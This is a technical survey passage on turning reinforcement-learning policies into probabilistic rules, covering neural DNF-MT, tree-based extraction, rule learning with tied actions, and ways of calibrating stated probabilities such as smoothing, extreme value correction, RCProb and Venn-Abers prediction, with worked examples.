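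The simplest method is to fit an ordinary decision tree to recorded state-action pairs, with the actions sampled from the policy. Each leaf gives the share of its pairs that have each action, instead of the most common action. Each path from the root to a leaf then becomes a rule.

If 200 recorded states reach a leaf and the policy pushed left in 120 of them, the rule gives pushing left a probability of 60%. Probabilities estimated from leaves with few states are unreliable, but smoothing and calibration, covered in the next section, can correct them.

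Even with unlimited data, the share can be ambiguous. Let p(s) = π(left|s), and let p̄ be the average of p(s) over the states in a leaf. If a recorded action counts as 1 for left and 0 for right, its variance within the leaf is p̄(1 − p̄). This variance has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(s)(1 − p(s)) + variance of p(s).

To see why, note that the first part equals p̄ minus the average of p(s)², and the second equals the average of p(s)² minus p̄². The first part is policy randomness. The second comes from differences between the states that the rule groups together. Three policies show how a leaf can report 50% for different reasons:

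| Probability of left in the leaf's states | Reported share of left | Average of p(1 − p) | Variance of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 in half, 0 in the other half | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 in half, 0.1 in the other half | 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The policy in the middle row is deterministic. It switches from left to right at some boundary inside the leaf, but the rule makes the choice look random.

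Anyone who can query the policy can compute both parts from π(left|s) in the leaf's states. If only recorded actions are available, splitting the leaf further gives some evidence of their sizes. Apart from sampling noise, a split can reduce only the variance of p(s), because no test on the state can predict a truly random choice. If another test produces one leaf near 0% and one near 100%, the original leaf mixed two regions. If no test helps, the policy may be random, or the tree may lack a feature it needs or be unable to follow a slanted boundary.

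When the policy's probabilities are available, fitting a regression tree directly to them is better. The tree chooses splits that reduce the variance of p(s), so it does not split on chance patterns in the sampled actions. Each leaf can also include the range of probabilities, which helps show whether the policy is random or deterministic. For example, a leaf that averages 50% left describes a random policy if the probability is between 48% and 52% in every recorded state, and a deterministic one if it is always either 0% or 100%.

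*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) computes the same kind of frequencies without a tree. It converts states into a limited set of symbols and counts how often the agent took each action under each symbol. For each symbol, it keeps only the most frequent action, provided that the number of cases (the support) and the action's share of them (the confidence) are high enough. In one test with a confidence threshold of 0.90, so few rules passed that the system used its fallback for every held-out decision. The paper also used a confidence threshold of 0.70 with a minimum support of 8.

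Filtering by confidence can exclude rules that accurately describe a random policy. If a policy pushes left 60% of the time under some condition, the confidence stays near 0.60 no matter how much data is recorded, so neither threshold would admit a rule. The gap in the rule set would look like a lack of data, even though the data describe the policy's behaviour there very well.

### How neural DNF-MT turns a network into rules

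*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) uses a network whose layers already resemble logical operations, which makes it easier to translate into rules. A tree, by contrast, has to approximate a network from the outside. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a logical formula written as an OR of ANDs. MT stands for mutex-tanh, the function that makes the outputs usable as probabilities.

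The inputs are facts about the state, such as "the hand is worth 18", with 1 for true and −1 for false. Each node computes

y = tanh(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + β), where β = δ(maxᵢ |wᵢ| − Σᵢ |wᵢ|).

The function tanh compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1. The setting δ determines the type of node: it acts as an AND if δ = 1 and as an OR if δ = −1. Suppose a node has two inputs, each with a weight of 6. Then β is −6 for an AND and +6 for an OR, and the values before tanh are as follows:

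| Inputs | Weighted sum | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| One true | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| Both false | −12 | −18 | −6 |

Since tanh(6) is almost exactly 1 and tanh(−6) almost exactly −1, each node gives the correct logical answer. A weight of −6 negates an input, and a weight of 0 ignores it. During training the weights can take any value, so the nodes only approximate logical operations. The size of δ rises from 0.1 to 1, because the network may fail to learn any rules if the logical constraint is at full strength from the start.

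The first layer consists of AND nodes, or conjunctions. The second has one OR node per action, with a value d_a before any compression. The action probabilities are

π(a|s) = exp(d_a) / Σₖ exp(dₖ).

With two actions and values of 0.4 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.6 and 0.4.

The network can learn from rewards, in which case it is the policy, or it can imitate an existing policy. After training, Baugh and colleagues extract the rules in four steps:

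1. **Pruning.** Remove every connection that can go without changing any action probability in any state by more than a small tolerance.
2. **Thresholding.** Set each weight in the AND layer to 6, −6 or 0, and replace tanh with a step function, so that every conjunction is either true or false. The OR layer keeps its original weights because it still has to produce probabilities.
3. **Second pruning.** Repeat the first step on the simplified network.
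4. **Rule extraction.** For each combination of true and false conjunctions that can occur, compute the action probabilities and write them down as a rule.

The result is a program in ProbLog, a version of the logic language Prolog that handles probabilities. A typical rule gives the action "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4 if the first conjunction is true and the second is false.

For a nearly deterministic policy, Baugh and colleagues threshold both layers to obtain an ordinary logic program. People can edit this program and translate it back into a network. In a corridor with three doors, edited programs solved two variants of the task with different end conditions, without retraining. Baugh and colleagues demonstrated such editing only for deterministic programs.

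### A corridor where the policy must be random

One of their test environments, adapted from a textbook example, shows why the probabilities matter. A corridor has four cells, numbered 0 to 3. The agent starts in cell 0, must reach cell 3, and loses one point per step. In cell 1 the controls are reversed, so going left moves the agent right and going right moves it left. An agent that knows its position can reach cell 3 in three steps by going left in cell 1 and right everywhere else.

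In the harder version, the agent sees only whether there is a wall on either side of it. It can recognise cell 0 by the wall on its left, but cells 1 and 2 look identical and require opposite actions. The state s in π(a|s) is what the agent sees, so the policy must use the same probabilities in both cells. One extracted program contains two rules:

- IF there is a wall on the left only, THEN left 0.041, right 0.959.
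- IF there is no wall on either side, THEN left 0.581, right 0.419.

One can calculate how well such rules perform. Let q be the probability of choosing right in the two look-alike cells, and assume for simplicity that the agent always goes right in cell 0. Let T₀, T₁ and T₂ be the expected numbers of steps to the goal from each cell. Then

T₀ = 1 + T₁,

T₁ = 1 + qT₀ + (1 − q)T₂,

T₂ = 1 + (1 − q)T₁.

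In the second equation, choosing right takes the agent back to cell 0 because the controls are reversed. In the third, choosing right ends the episode, so only the other choice adds further steps. Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives T₁ = 2 + (1 − q + q²)T₁, and therefore

T₀ = 1 + 2/(q(1 − q)).

| Probability of right, q | Expected steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 23.2 |
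| 0.419 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 1 | infinite |

The extracted rule is therefore close to the best possible. If we include the 4.1% chance of going left in cell 0, and assume the wall then keeps the agent in place, the expected number of steps rises to about 9.3. This agrees well with the average return of −9.34 that the full version of *Neural DNF-MT* reports for 16 trained networks before extraction.

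Rounding the second rule to its most likely action would trap the agent. It would always choose left in the look-alike cells and move back and forth between cells 1 and 2. Always choosing right would trap it between cells 0 and 1. In the experiments, such an agent would reach the 50-step limit, even though the rounded rules have an action fidelity of 100%.

The exact probabilities matter much less than having some randomness. Any q from 0.3 to 0.7 gives at most about 10.5 expected steps, so a good return is only weak evidence that a stated probability of 0.419 is accurate. But too little randomness lowers the return. An agent that usually took the action with the highest estimated value, and occasionally moved at random, averaged a return of −30.7.

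The corridor also shows how a 50% leaf can be ambiguous. Suppose a tree's only input is the walls, but it imitates the deterministic policy that uses the agent's position. In every run of that policy, the agent visits cells 1 and 2 once each, going left in cell 1 and right in cell 2. The tree's leaf would give left 50%, right 50%, which looks much like the extracted rule, although the policy it describes has no randomness. An agent that followed the tree's rule would need nine steps on average instead of three.

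Correctly extracted probabilities do not explain why a policy is random. In a corridor with five cells, right is the correct choice in two of the three look-alike cells, so the extracted rule gives moving right a probability of 67.4%. But in a corridor with eleven cells, one program splits its choice 75.6% to 24.4% at the far end, where only one direction makes sense. Baugh and colleagues explain that the agent rarely reached that end in training. A reader who saw only the probabilities could mistake this split for a deliberate strategy.

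### What the extraction loses

The table compares average returns before and after extraction, with actions sampled from the stated probabilities. The returns for the rules come from the simplified networks, because running ProbLog is slow, but the networks and the rules give the same probabilities to three decimal places.

| Task | Trained network | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 4 cells | −9.34 | −9.61 |
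| Corridor, 5 cells | −14.21 | −15.36 |
| Corridor, 11 cells | −17.43 | −17.36 |
| Blackjack | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.42 | 7.60 |

The loss is clearest in Blackjack, where the win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8% after extraction. Baugh and colleagues also compared the policies with a reference policy from the textbook. The share of states in which the most likely action differed from the reference rose from 20.66% to 27.92%, so the extracted rules must differ from their networks on the most likely action in at least 7.26% of states on average. The comparison doesn't directly measure how faithful the rules are to the networks, and it doesn't show how far the probabilities moved because it considers only the most likely action.

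In Taxi, the network imitated an existing policy. The average return rose, but in 2 of the 10 evaluations of the extracted rules, some episodes were still unfinished after 200 steps. When the simplified networks always took their most likely action, they failed from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting positions. The average return may have risen despite these failures because the trained networks earned more when they took their most likely action (7.93) than when they drew actions at random according to their probabilities (7.42). If extraction made the probabilities more extreme, most episodes would have improved slightly while a few failed.

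Baugh and colleagues attribute the losses to thresholding. In one of their deterministic programs, an OR node combined three conjunctions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state, the conjunctions had values of −0.51, 0.92 and −0.78. The third had the largest weight, so the node's output was negative, meaning false. Thresholding made all three weights equal, so the one true conjunction was enough to make the node true, and the program then recommended two actions at once. In probabilistic programs the OR layer keeps its weights, but thresholding a conjunction from −0.51 to −1 still shifts every probability that depends on it.

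The other drawback is length. If C conjunctions remain after pruning, a program can have up to 2^C rules, one for each combination of true and false. One Blackjack program has 37 conjunctions, which allow about 137 billion combinations. Only 201 of these became rules, but that is still a lot for a game with 280 situations (18 totals without a usable ace and 10 with one, each against 10 possible dealer cards). A table with one probability per situation would be almost as short and much easier to use.

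The individual rules are also hard to read. Each published Blackjack rule lists all 37 conjunctions and whether each is true or false. Two of these rules have nearly identical lists and give sticking a probability of 90.7% and 90.0%. One conjunction requires that the hand is not worth 22 or 28, although the game is already over at those totals. In Taxi, each rule lists more than 50 conjunctions, some of which exclude over a hundred numbered states. One rule gives moving down a probability of 59.5% and moving left 40.5%. The taxi may have to go both down and left, in either order, but a person would have to decode the state numbers to find out.

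### Methods that use probabilities but do not report them

Other methods use a policy's probabilities to obtain better or shorter rules, but their final rules name only one action. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, adapted CN2, a rule-learning algorithm from 1989 that builds an ordered list by repeatedly searching for the best next rule. Their version treats nearly tied actions as interchangeable. For each recorded state, it accepts every action in the set

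L(s) = {a : π(a|s) ≥ τ maxₐ′ π(a′|s)},

with τ = 0.9. If three actions have probabilities of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04, the cutoff is 0.45, so either of the first two counts as correct.

The algorithm scores a candidate rule by

(Ê/E) × (P̂/Ê − P/E).

Here E is the number of recorded states and Ê is the number that the rule covers. P is the number of recorded states in which the rule's action is acceptable, and P̂ is the number of covered states in which it is. Suppose going right is acceptable in 800 of 1,000 states, and a rule for going right covers 500 states, including 480 where that action is acceptable. The rule's score is 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.80) = 0.08. A rule can score well by covering many states or by being right unusually often, and accepting ties makes both easier.

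Coppens and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a 20 × 20 grid in which the agent must reach the top right corner. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. When standard CN2 received one of the tied actions at random for each cell, it divided the grid into a patchwork of regions. The new version needed only two rules: go right until the edge, then go up.

These two rules did not account for a patch of mud in the middle of the grid, which carries a penalty. A second stage corrects such mistakes by running the original policy, finding states where the rules would lead to a different action, and searching for more specific rules that fit those states. In a level of a Mario game, the first stage produced ten rules, seven of them for jumping. With these rules, Mario did not move right often enough to finish the level. After refinement, the rules got about as much reward as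 the original policy over 50 episodes.

The short rules leave out how the original policy behaves when actions are tied. Suppose a policy in the grid chose between up and right with equal probability. From the bottom left corner, it would have to go right 19 times in a row to take the route the rules describe, which would happen about once in 524,288 attempts.

Treating tied actions as interchangeable can also fail completely. Coppens and colleagues justify it by noting that their training algorithm gives similar probabilities to actions of similar quality. In the four-cell corridor, the actions have probabilities of 0.581 and 0.419, so the cutoff would be 0.523 and only left would qualify. Even if the actions were exactly tied, the rule would still name only one and trap the agent, which needs a mixture of both.

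Garrido-Merchán's Prolog rules also name only the most likely action. On control tasks with four to six features, they outperformed set-valued CN2 but earned less reward than ordinary decision trees and VIPER.

Stieger's TU Wien thesis, *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses probabilities to decide where a tree should split. Stieger defines the policy's certainty in a state as the probability of its most likely action. One type of tree weights each recorded action by this certainty when computing the Gini index. Another weights each action by 1 minus the certainty, which emphasises states near the boundary between actions.

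Suppose a group contains two states labelled left with certainty 0.9 and two labelled right with certainty 0.6. The ordinary share of left is 50%. Weighting by certainty raises it to 1.8/3.0 = 60%, and weighting by uncertainty lowers it to 0.2/1.0 = 20%. None of these equals the policy's average probability of going left, which is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 65%. The weighted shares are therefore useful only for choosing splits, and Stieger's leaves report a single action.

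Stieger tested these trees on cart-pole, Mountain Car and LunarLander. Across all settings, ordinary trees solved 29.2% of episodes, certainty-weighted trees 29.4% and uncertainty-weighted trees 28.2%. The difference between ordinary and certainty-weighted trees was not statistically significant. Uncertainty weighting helped only in trees of depth 2, where it raised the share of solved episodes from 1.0% to 1.9%. At depth 3, it lowered the share from 40.7% to 38.0%.

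Stieger's certainty also means different things for PPO and DQN. For PPO, it is the policy's actual probability of taking the action. For DQN, Stieger computes it from the action values with the same exponential formula as in neural DNF-MT. Action values of 100 and 99 then give the first action a certainty of 0.73, although the policy would always take it. The certainty therefore reflects how close the action values are, not how often the policy takes the action.

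### Percentages and degrees with other meanings

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a system whose explanations do contain percentages. The system answers questions about recorded behaviour, such as when an agent that controls mobile-phone antennas will tilt one upwards. Each answer lists conditions, such as low throughput combined with a high tilt, and gives a percentage for each, such as 19.31% or 4.22%.

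To find the conditions, the system sorts each feature into levels such as low, medium and high, groups similar states into clusters, and keeps what the most frequent states in each cluster have in common. To turn the conditions into rules, it needs a weight for each pair of condition and action. Terra and colleagues compared four weights. The hypothetical example below has 1,000 recorded steps. The agent tilts the antenna up in 200, the condition holds in 100, and both are true in 60.

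| Weight | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all upward tilts that occur under the condition | 60/200 | 30% |
| Share of steps under the condition in which the agent tilts up | 60/100 | 60% |
| Share of all steps with both the condition and an upward tilt | 60/1,000 | 6% |
| Product of the 30% and the 6% | 0.30 × 0.06 | 1.8% |

Only the 60% estimates the probability that a probabilistic rule should give. The 30% describes where upward tilts usually happen. A percentage in a text explanation could be either, and people could easily confuse them. In the experiments, rules weighted by the share under the condition matched the recorded actions 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% to 66.8% for the other weights. The rules always select the action with the highest total weight, so the percentages describe the data and do not make the rules' behaviour random.

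The percentages probably do not describe random policies either. Terra and colleagues used DQN agents, which are normally deterministic after training. If such an agent tilts up in 60% of the steps under some condition, the condition is probably too broad. Increasing the number of levels per feature from two to five raised average accuracy from 74.7% to 80.2% and reduced the average number of conditions that appeared under more than one action from 2.9 to 0.8. This supports the explanation, because finer conditions can separate states in which the policy acts differently but could not have removed real randomness.

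Fuzzy rules contain numbers between 0 and 1 that look even more like probabilities. A condition such as "the altitude is high" can be partly true of a state, and the state's degree of membership measures how well it fits the condition. *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules* (Araballi, Khan and Mohan, 2026) used such rules to imitate a PPO policy for a version of LunarLander with continuous engine settings.

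Their method groups the recorded states into clusters and creates one rule per cluster. In the triangular version, a feature's membership is 1 at the cluster's centre and falls in a straight line to 0 on either side. Multiplying the memberships of all the features gives the rule's firing strength αᵢ(s). Each rule also has a linear formula fᵢ(s) for the engine settings, and the surrogate's action is the weighted average

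a(s) = Σᵢ αᵢ(s) fᵢ(s) / Σᵢ αᵢ(s).

If two rules fire with strengths of 0.7 and 0.28, their weights are 0.71 and 0.29. The surrogate applies the same weighted blend of both formulas on every visit to that state, rather than following the first rule 71% of the time. If one rule sets the side thruster to −1 and another sets it to +1, with equal strengths, the blend is 0, or no sideways thrust. A random policy that chose each setting half the time would never produce 0.

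Four fuzzy rules matched 97.8% of the policy's actions, while 16 rules matched 81.5% and a decision tree with 16 leaves matched 60.1%. Araballi and colleagues suggest that the policy has only a few main modes of behaviour, and that using more rules splits them. The rules still need careful reading, because the published interpretations describe side-thruster settings of +0.71 and −1.74 as corrections to the right, although their signs are opposite and the second is outside the permitted range of −1 to 1.

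For continuous actions, PPO usually learns a Gaussian distribution of settings in each state. Formulas fitted to recorded actions can recover the mean of that distribution but not its spread. A rule that stated both would need a distribution as its conclusion. The rules of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, like the fuzzy rules, instead use linear formulas that give a single value for each setting.

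## Making the stated probabilities reliable

Percentages calculated from recorded data tend to be too extreme because many rules cover only a few cases and the search for rules favours those that look good by chance. Most research on correcting these percentages concerns classifiers, so its results need some adaptation for policies.

### Rules that cover few cases

Suppose a cart-pole rule covers five recorded states and the policy pushed left in all of them. The share of left pushes is 5/5, so the rule gives pushing left a probability of 1. But a policy that pushes left only 60% of the time would produce the same record with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The rule also gives pushing right a probability of 0, so a single push to the right makes its log-loss infinite.

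Laplace smoothing adds one imaginary case of each action before computing the shares. If a rule covers n states, the policy took action a in nₐ of them, and there are K actions, the estimate is

p(a) = (nₐ + 1)/(n + K).

With this correction, five left pushes out of five give a probability of 6/7, or 86%, while 500 out of 500 give 99.8%. The correction can be too strong when there are many actions. RoadRunner has 18 actions, so a rule with five identical cases would give the observed action a probability of only 6/23, or 26%.

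The m-estimate is more flexible. It adds m imaginary cases and divides them among the actions according to a prior probability p₀(a), which is usually the action's share of the whole dataset:

p(a) = (nₐ + m p₀(a))/(n + m).

If the policy pushes left in 80% of all recorded states and m = 5, the rule with five left pushes gives (5 + 4)/10 = 90%. Laplace smoothing is the special case in which m = K and every action has the same prior.

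*Probability Estimation and Aggregation for Rule Learning* (Sulzmann and Fürnkranz, 2010) compared these estimates on 33 classification datasets. The m-estimate usually did best, and setting m to 2, 5 or 10 made little difference. However, the paper measured only how well the probabilities ranked the cases. Halving every probability would leave the ranking unchanged, so a good ranking does not show that the probabilities are accurate.

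### Rules that win a search

Smoothing does not account for how an algorithm found a rule. Suppose a policy pushes left with probability 50% in every state, and an algorithm considers 100 rules that each cover five different states. Any one rule has a 1 in 32 chance of covering only left pushes, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. An algorithm that keeps the rule with the highest share of left pushes would almost always report 100% where the true probability is 50%.

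*Extreme value correction* (Možina, Demšar and colleagues, 2018) shows that a rule search can overstate probabilities, using 300 artificial datasets with known probabilities. Each dataset had 1,024 cases and ten yes-or-no features, five irrelevant. The search always found a rule whose cases all belonged to one class, so its stated probability was 1. The true probabilities ranged from 0.5 to 1.

The m-estimate solves only part of this problem. *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It*, an earlier paper by Možina, Demšar and colleagues with the same experimental design, found that raising m from 0 to 50 reduced the mean squared error of the stated probabilities from 0.119 to 0.009. But the m-estimate lowered all the probabilities by about the same amount, so they remained too high for rules with a low true probability and became too low for rules with a high one.

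The correction that Možina and colleagues propose takes the extent of the search into account:

1. Shuffle the class labels, so that no feature has any real relation to the class.
2. Run the search on the shuffled data and record the score of the best rule. The score is a likelihood ratio, which measures how far a rule's class shares depart from those of the whole dataset.
3. Repeat this many times to learn how high the best score tends to be by chance.
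4. For a rule found in the real data, calculate the probability that chance alone would produce a winner with at least its score.
5. Find the score that would be equally improbable for a single rule chosen in advance, and convert it back into a class share.

In their example, a dataset has 20 cases, half of them positive, and the search finds a rule that covers 10 cases, 8 of them positive. The rule's score is 7.7, and a search of that size would by chance find a rule scoring at least that high about 9% of the time. A single rule chosen in advance would need a score of about 2.9 to be equally improbable. If the class totals stay fixed, correcting the score to 2.9 lowers the rule's stated probability from 80% to about 69%.

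### Scoring a rule's probabilities

One tests the corrected probabilities on held-out cases, which played no part in finding the rules. Three scores are common. Log-loss, introduced earlier, is the average of −ln π̂(aᵢ|sᵢ) over the recorded actions. The Brier score is the average squared error over all the actions:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ (π̂(a|sᵢ) − 1[aᵢ = a])².

Expected calibration error groups the cases into bins by the probability of the predicted action, for example 0.8 to 0.9. It then compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

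ECE = Σ_b (N_b/N) |share correct in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|.

Suppose a rule predicts one class and is right in six of seven held-out cases. The table shows the scores for three possible stated probabilities. A stated probability of 1 would make the log-loss infinite, so the other class's zero probability is usually replaced with a tiny number, here 10⁻¹⁵.

| Stated probability | Log-loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
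|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 4.93 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 0.956 | 0.48 | 0.264 | 0.099 |
| 0.857 | 0.41 | 0.245 | 0 |

Lowering the stated probability from 1 to 0.956 reduces log-loss by 90% but the Brier score by only 7%. The log-loss improvement depends heavily on the tiny number used in place of zero probabilities to keep the logarithm finite, so the two scores are best read together.

A rule can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. If a policy pushes left in 60% of all states, a rule that gives a 60% probability of pushing left in every state is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show when the policy pushes left. Log-loss and the Brier score penalise such a rule if more specific predictions are possible.

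### How RCProb turns an ensemble into probabilistic rules

Obregon (2026), in *RCProb*, combines the two remedies for single surrogates. The method starts with a tree ensemble, either a random forest (a variant of bagging) or a gradient-boosted one, and condenses it into a short list of probabilistic rules. It builds on RuleCOSI+, a method that Obregon and Jung published in 2023, which works as follows:

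1. **Extraction.** Turn every path from root to leaf in every tree into a rule.
2. **Combination.** Pair each rule from the first tree with each rule from the second, and join their conditions with AND. Discard pairs that cover too few cases or whose predicted class is too rare among them.
3. **Pruning.** Keep the best rule, set aside the cases it covers, and repeat with the remaining cases.
4. **Generalisation.** Remove conditions from the surviving rules as long as a cautious estimate of their error improves.
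5. **Repetition.** Keep the new list if it is better than the old one, and combine it with the next tree's rules. After the last tree, add a default rule for cases that no other rule covers.

The result is an ordered list in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. RuleCOSI+ uses each rule's training share both to guide the search and as the rule's stated probability, so small counts and selection make that probability less reliable. In Obregon's experiments, more than 70% of its non-default rules had a stated probability of exactly 1.

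RCProb replaces the training share with other estimates. When it combines and generalises rules, it uses Naive Bayes, a method that treats the conditions of a rule as independent pieces of evidence. For class y and a rule r with conditions c,

p_NB(y|r) ∝ p(y) Π_c p(c|y), where p(c|y) = (N_{c,y} + 1)/(N_y + 2).

N_y is the number of training cases in class y, and N_{c,y} is the number of those that meet condition c. The algorithm computes these counts once and reuses them instead of recounting the classes for every candidate.

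Suppose the data contain 50 left pushes and 50 right pushes. One condition holds for 40 of the left pushes and 10 of the right, and another holds for 30 of the left and 20 of the right. The evidence for left is 41/52 × 31/52 = 0.470, and the evidence for right is 11/52 × 21/52 = 0.085. The rule with both conditions therefore gives left a probability of 0.470/0.555 = 85%.

Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice when conditions overlap in meaning. Suppose another condition held in exactly the same states as the 40-and-10 one. Adding it to a rule that already includes the 40-and-10 condition would not change which states the rule covers, so the true share of left would still be 80%, but Naive Bayes would raise its estimate to 93%.

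For the final rules, RCProb therefore combines the Naive Bayes estimate with an m-estimate. The prior, q, comes from the ensemble's own leaves instead of the whole dataset:

p̃(y|r) = (N_{r,y} + τ q_y)/(N_r + τ).

N_r is the rule's support, the number of training cases it covers, and N_{r,y} is the number of those cases in class y. The prior has the weight of τ = 5 cases, or of N_r cases if the rule covers fewer than five. When two rules merge, RCProb multiplies their priors and rescales the result. Two leaves that each assign left a probability of 80% produce a prior of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94%, which is more extreme than the 80% that a random forest would get by averaging.

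The stated probability is a mixture whose weights depend on the rule's support:

p̂(y|r) = λ p_NB(y|r) + (1 − λ) p̃(y|r), where λ = N_r/(N_r + 50).

For example, a rule might have a Naive Bayes estimate of 85% and a prior of 80%. If it covers five states, all with left pushes, the m-estimate is 90% and λ is 0.09, so its stated probability is 90%. If it covers 200 states, 190 of them with left pushes, the m-estimate is 95% but λ is 0.8, so its stated probability is 87%.

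When a rule has plenty of data, RCProb moves towards the Naive Bayes estimate rather than the share counted for that rule. This is unusual, because the Naive Bayes estimate can be wrong however much data there is. The choice still did well in a small test. When Obregon raised the constant from 50 to as much as 400, which gives the m-estimate more weight, log-loss became slightly worse. One possible reason is that the search makes the counted shares of the winning rules too high, while the Naive Bayes estimate uses counts from the whole dataset.

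### What RCProb improves

Obregon tested the method on 23 classification datasets with 90 to 17,898 cases each. The table shows averages over the datasets. Fidelity here is the share of held-out cases in which the rules and the ensemble predict the same class.

| | Random forest: RuleCOSI+ | Random forest: RCProb | Boosting: RuleCOSI+ | Boosting: RCProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 1.900 | 0.443 | 1.695 | 0.494 |
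| Brier score | 0.228 | 0.210 | 0.223 | 0.210 |
| Calibration error | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.057 |
| Fidelity | 90.9% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Number of rules | 35.8 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 14.5 |
| Conditions per rule | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

Obregon also calculated the percentage change on each dataset. For random forests, the median reductions were 71.9% in log-loss and 38.7% in the number of rules. For boosting, they were 62.5% and 38.5%. The remaining rules tended to be longer. RCProb was no faster than RuleCOSI+.

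The log-loss figures overstate the improvement in the probabilities. Obregon replaced zero probabilities with 10⁻¹⁵, so each wrong prediction made with a probability of 1 added 34.5 to the total before averaging. RCProb never assigns a probability of exactly 1, so it avoids most of this penalty. The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, and the difference in calibration error was significant only for random forests. RCProb is still overconfident. Its average stated probability was 91%, but only 86% of its predictions were correct.

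The middle row of the earlier scoring table comes from one of Obregon's examples, on treating warts by freezing. Both methods produced the same rule: IF treatment began within 8.125 months AND the patient is at most 50 years old, THEN treatment succeeds. All 33 training cases were successes, so RuleCOSI+ assigned the rule a probability of 100%, while RCProb assigned it 95.6%. Six of the seven held-out patients recovered. Seven patients are too few to establish the true rate, but the one failure shows that 100% was too high.

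Calibration error is a poor target by itself because a surrogate can have a low calibration error and still match the model poorly. DefragTrees, another method in the comparison, had the lowest calibration error on random forests, 0.040, but its lists of about three rules matched the forest in only 76% of cases. Its calibration error was low because its stated probabilities averaged 72%, close to that match rate.

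A simpler alternative is to keep the RuleCOSI+ rules and correct their probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With T = 2, a 90% to 10% split becomes 75% to 25%. One chooses T to minimise log-loss on a separate calibration set. Obregon compared this with RCProb on six of the datasets:

| Log-loss | Random forest | Boosting |
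|---|---|---|
| RuleCOSI+ | 1.139 | 0.967 |
| RuleCOSI+ with temperature scaling | 0.290 | 0.269 |
| RCProb | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| RCProb with temperature scaling | 0.222 | 0.222 |

Temperature scaling thus achieves most of the improvement with a single parameter. A more flexible correction brought RuleCOSI+ to 0.247 and 0.228, about level with uncorrected RCProb, but that correction can change which class a rule predicts. RCProb's main advantages are that it needs no calibration set and produces fewer rules. Temperature scaling also cannot give different probabilities to two rules that both state 100%, even if one covers five cases and the other 500.

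### Calibrating rules with held-out data

An earlier method, from *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, COPA 2022), attaches an interval to each rule instead of a single number. The paper fits decision trees to the classes that a neural network predicted. The share of the majority class in a leaf estimates how often the tree and the network agree there. This estimate is usually too high because the tree's splits are chosen to fit the training data.

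To correct it, Johansson and colleagues used a technique called Venn-Abers prediction, with a calibration set that was not used to train the network or the tree. A new case's label must be either 0 or 1, so the technique tries both. It adds the case to the calibration set with label 0 and fits a non-decreasing step function that converts the tree's scores into observed frequencies. The function's value for the new case is p₀. Repeating the procedure with label 1 gives p₁, and the two values form the interval.

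If a leaf has its own step in this function and k of its n calibration cases have label 1, the interval runs from

p₀ = k/(n + 1) to p₁ = (k + 1)/(n + 1).

Five out of five gives an interval from 83% to 100%, and 500 out of 500 gives one from 99.8% to 100%, so the interval narrows as the evidence grows. When Johansson and colleagues needed a single number, they used p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). In this simple case it equals (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace smoothing. Five out of five therefore gives 6/7 again, but the counts now come from data that the search never used.

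They illustrated the method with a network that predicts whether a molecule blocks a liver enzyme. One leaf covers molecules with a low tendency to dissolve in fat and predicts no blocking, with an interval of 96.1% to 100%. Another leaf, which they label "indecisive", has an interval of 45.1% to 65.6%. Because the network is deterministic, this interval reflects only that the leaf contains molecules the network classifies differently.

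On 25 two-class datasets, the uncalibrated trees overstated their agreement with the networks by six percentage points on average. Calibration reduced the average calibration error from 0.064 to 0.018, while the actual agreement stayed at 88%.

Venn-Abers prediction also has a mathematical guarantee that, of its two values, the one computed with the correct label is calibrated. For example, among all cases in which that value is 0.9, 90% have label 1 on average. The guarantee covers agreement with the network, not whether the network is right. It holds on average over new cases, so an individual leaf can still be wrong, and the interval is not a 95% confidence interval. It also requires exchangeability, meaning the calibration cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one fixed source meet this condition.

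### What must change for a policy

In RCProb's experiments, the probabilities estimate how often each class is correct. To describe a policy, one would train the ensemble with the policy's recorded actions as labels, then extract rules from the ensemble. The probabilities would then estimate how often the policy takes each action, provided the recorded actions are sampled from π(a|s) and are not just the most likely action in each state. One should also compare the rules with the policy directly, since rules that match the ensemble may repeat its errors.

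States from the same episode are related, so they contain less information than the same number of independent cases. Suppose a rule covers n states, with c from each episode, and the actions within an episode have correlation ρ. The equivalent number of independent cases is roughly

n/(1 + (c − 1)ρ).

With 50 states from each of ten episodes and ρ = 0.1, the 500 states carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. Using 500 would give too much weight to the recorded share in the m-estimate, or to the Naive Bayes estimate in RCProb's mixture. If the policy draws each action independently and has the same probability of pushing left in every state that the rule covers, ρ is 0 and no correction is needed. The correction is needed when that probability varies across those states and each episode visits only some of them.

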